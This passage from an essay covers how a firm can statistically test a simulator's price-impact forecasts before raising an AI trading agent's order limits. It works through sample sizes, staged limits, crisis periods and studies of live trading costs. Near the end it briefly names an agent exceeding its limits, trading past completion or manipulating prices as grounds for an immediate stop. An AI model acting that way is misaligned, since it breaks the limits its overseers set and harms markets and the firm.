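Averaging over n independent orders reduces the noise to 100/√n, which is the standard error. A common standard for a convincing result is an effect three standard errors from zero. That requires:

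n = 9 × σ² / P² = 9 × 100² / 10² = 900

Here σ is the noise in one order and P is the effect to detect. Nigmatulin and colleagues use the same rule to decide how many simulations to run.

Detecting some impact is a weak test of the simulator, because a simulator that predicts 10 bp would pass even if the true impact were 15 bp. Detecting that 5 bp difference takes 9 × 100² / 5² = 3,600 orders. This calculation ignores random error in the forecast, which is reasonable if the firm has run enough simulations to make that error negligible.

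Even these numbers are optimistic. With 900 orders, a true impact of 10 bp is exactly three standard errors, so the measured figure will fall short of the threshold about half the time. The table also gives the number of orders for an 80% chance of success, and the number for an experiment with random delays, where both groups are noisy:

| Question | Gap to detect | Orders, simple formula | Orders for an 80% chance | Orders in each group with random delays, simple formula |
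|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an impact, if the truth is 10 bp? | 10 bp | 900 | 1,480 | 1,800 |
| Is the impact 15 bp instead of 10 bp? | 5 bp | 3,600 | 5,900 | 7,200 |

At ten orders a day, 3,600 orders would take nearly a year and a half. A policy retrained every night would have changed hundreds of times by then.

One way to shorten the test is to execute each order faster, because noise grows with time but impact, under the square-root law, does not. Buying the same 1% in a tenth of the day lowers the noise to 63 bp and the first requirement from 900 orders to 360. But this tests the agent only if it would really trade that fast.

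The firm can also subtract market-wide price moves, as *distilled impact* does. If this lowered the noise from 100 to 70 bp, 441 orders would be enough.

A third way is to make better use of the data from each order. In *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost*, Eisler and Muhle-Karbe (2024) model an order for 2,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $500 million, spread over a day. Impact costs about $145,000 on average, but random price moves change the cost by about $2.9 million either way. Even after 1,000 such orders, the average impact cost is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Giving more weight to price changes early in the order, when impact builds fastest, makes the estimate much more precise. In their model, this and a similar improvement for spread costs raise the signal-to-noise ratio six or seven times, which would cut the number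 of orders needed by a factor of 36 to 49.

However, they assume that the firm already knows how fast impact fades. If the firm takes that speed from the simulator it is testing, the test is no longer independent.

All these calculations also assume independent orders. Ten purchases on the same afternoon share the same market move, so they contain much less information than ten purchases on different days. A firm therefore can't make up for a short test by sending more orders each day. In simulations by Nigmatulin and colleagues that used fewer than five trading days, the margin of error often looked smaller than with the full sample, yet it contained the full-sample result only 40% to 68% of the time.

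### From small orders to large ones, and from calm to crisis

Order limits at launch make price impact hard to detect. If the agent may buy only 0.01% of the daily volume, the predicted impact is 1 bp. The firm would need 90,000 orders to detect that impact if the agent takes a quarter of the day to fill each one. If the agent fills each order in about a minute, the noise falls to 10 bp and 900 orders are enough in theory. But 1 bp is a single tick on a $100 share, so small errors in measuring the bid-ask spread could be as large as the impact.

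Suppose the firm confirms the 1 bp price move. A simulator with an exponent of 0.5 would predict that an order 100 times as large moves the price by 10 bp. One with an exponent of 0.93, like one of the neural networks tested on AMD shares, would predict 72 bp. Both simulators pass the test on small orders, so the firm can distinguish between them only by trading larger ones.

Raising the limits in steps therefore makes sense, with each step treated as a new test. If an order for 1% of daily volume has an impact of 10 bp, the predicted impact of an order four times as large is 20 bp under one exponent and about 36 bp under the other. Detecting that 16 bp gap takes only about 350 orders if the noise is still 100 bp. Later steps are easier to test than the first, but mistakes also cost more.

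Small trades by one agent also don't show how other traders will adapt to it once it trades in large amounts, or what happens when fifty copies trade at once.

A forecast for a crisis is harder still to check, because the firm can't arrange a crisis. Suppose volatility rises fourfold for five days and the agent sends ten orders a day. The square-root law predicts an impact of 40 bp for an order of 1% of the volume, but the noise is now 400 bp. With only 50 orders, an impact below about 170 bp wouldn't stand out from the noise, so the firm could go through the crisis without learning whether its forecast was four times too low. Limits that tighten automatically when trading becomes thin protect the firm better than evidence from calm months.

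### What large sets of live trades show

The best evidence that live trades can show that a cost model is wrong comes from the records of an asset manager, which Swedroe identifies in *Trading Cost Truths* as AQR Capital Management. *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, a preliminary draft by Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2012), covers 5.3 million of the manager's orders, worth $721 billion, in 19 countries from 1998 to 2011.

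The average order was 1.2% of the day's volume and cost about 12 bp relative to the starting price, and the median cost was 8 bp. The square-root law, with Y at 0.5 and a daily volatility of 200 bp, gives about 7 bp for an order of the average size, which is in the right range. Earlier studies, which mostly estimated costs from public prices and trades, had produced figures about ten times higher. This difference greatly affects estimates of how large a strategy can profitably grow. One earlier study found that funds buying recent winners could grow to only $2 billion to $5 billion before costs used up their profits. Frazzini and colleagues put the limit at $52 billion for a somewhat different version of the strategy in the United States.

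The earlier models measured the cost to an average trader, and they may have measured it correctly. AQR's algorithms, however, traded patiently, mostly with limit orders of random size sent at random times. An AI agent that buys with market orders would probably have higher trading costs than AQR did. A cost model fitted to one way of trading can be wrong by a factor of ten for another, and a learned policy may well trade in a way that nobody has measured.

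The study also has a good check for news bias. When a client puts new money into an index fund, the fund has to buy the shares in the index whatever the news. These first purchases had the same trading costs as other trades. An AI trading firm could look for similar orders of its own, and doing so would be cheaper than using random delays.

Even with millions of orders, the standard errors were typically close to 1 bp. If the orders had been independent, each with noise of 100 bp, the standard error would have been about 0.04 bp. Part of the gap reflects real changes in costs over the years, but orders sent in the same month also aren't independent of each other.

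A later version, *Trading Costs*, comes closer to making a forecast and then comparing it with the result. Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2018) fitted a model to $1.7 trillion of trades, then used it to predict other traders' costs. According to Institutional Investor's *AQR Investor Worries Over Trading Costs May Be Overblown*, they found the model accurately predicted the costs of two index funds, Vanguard's S&P 500 fund and the iShares Russell 2000 ETF.

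This is encouraging, with some reservations. Two of the researchers worked at AQR and the third consulted for it, and AQR invests in the kinds of strategies that look better when trading costs are low. *Price Impact* (2026) also warns that estimates from institutional trades don't apply to all American shares, because institutions mostly trade the bigger and more liquid ones. Finally, the model was a formula fitted to past costs, so its success doesn't show whether a simulated market can predict them.

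No published study seems to compare a simulator's impact forecast with live results for learned policies. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) is typical of the existing work. In a simulator, its best reinforcement-learning policy had a shortfall of 2.1 bp, compared with 5.2 bp for a standard schedule that follows market volume. But the paper says these results are not predictions of live execution, and its impact model explained only about 2% to 10% of the variation in the data used to fit it.

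The Canadian bank RBC already uses a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm called Aiden to execute clients' share orders, according to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*. Such a bank could compare simulated results with live ones using orders it has to execute anyway.

### Live contests measure returns

Public tests of language-model traders might seem like a substitute for small live trades. In the first season of Alpha Arena, in late 2025, several models each traded crypto futures with $10,000 of real money. LiveTradeBench gives models live prices and news and scores the portfolios they choose. Live data has an advantage over old data because a model can't remember what happened next.

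But these contests rank the models by their returns, which depend mostly on whether prices went the right way. An agent that bought before a 5% rise ranks well whether its order cost 1 bp or 20 bp. Nobody records what the price would have done without the order, or randomly delays some orders to find out. A score based on portfolio weights doesn't involve an execution price.

The accounts are also too small to measure price impact. In a market that trades $1 billion a day, with the usual values for Y and volatility, a $10,000 order has an impact of about 0.3 bp. Even if the order is executed so quickly that the noise is only 10 bp, detecting the impact would take about 9,000 orders. A model that wins every contest could therefore still have ruinous trading costs when run with $100 million.

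### When to raise the limit, retest or stop

The firm should fix its decision rule along with the forecast. Suppose the simulator predicts 10 bp, and the firm decides that it can't accept an impact of 15 bp or more. It plans 5,900 independent orders, which gives a standard error of 1.3 bp, so three standard errors are 3.9 bp. A reasonable rule would be:

| Measured impact | What it means | Decision |
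|---|---|---|
| Below 6.1 bp | The simulator overstates impact | Keep the limit, correct the simulator and retest |
| 6.1 to 11.1 bp | Consistent with the forecast and clearly below 15 bp | Raise the order size up to fourfold, with a new forecast |
| 11.1 to 13.9 bp | Consistent with the forecast but not clearly below 15 bp | Keep the limit and send one more batch of a size fixed in advance |
| 13.9 to 18.9 bp | The simulator understates impact | Lower the limit, correct the simulator and retest |
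| Above 18.9 bp | Clearly above 15 bp | Stop |

The firm should not check the results every day and raise the limit on the first good one, because a bad simulator will eventually pass by luck if it is checked often enough.

Regardless of the table, the firm should stop the agent at once if it exceeds a limit, keeps trading after its order is complete, or appears to manipulate the price. One clear case is enough, because these are faults in the agent's behaviour. As with the tests before launch, the firm should repeat the live test after any material change to the agent.

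A large price move during a single order is weaker evidence. With noise of 100 bp, the price would move against about eight of the 5,900 orders by more than 300 bp by chance, and probably against more in practice because extreme moves are common in real markets. The firm should pause and look at what happened, but it should not automatically abandon the agent.

A supervisor could apply the same rule without running any trades. It would need the dated forecast, the exact versions of the agent and the simulator, and a list of every order, including cancelled and unfinished ones. Otherwise, a firm could run several tests and submit only the best result.

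Many firms will never send 5,900 comparable orders. It makes sense to leave their limits low, because a firm that trades too little to measure its impact usually has little need for a higher limit. The exception is an agent that thousands of customers run through the same broker. Each customer sends too few orders to test, but the broker could pool them, counting orders sent at the same moment as one large order.
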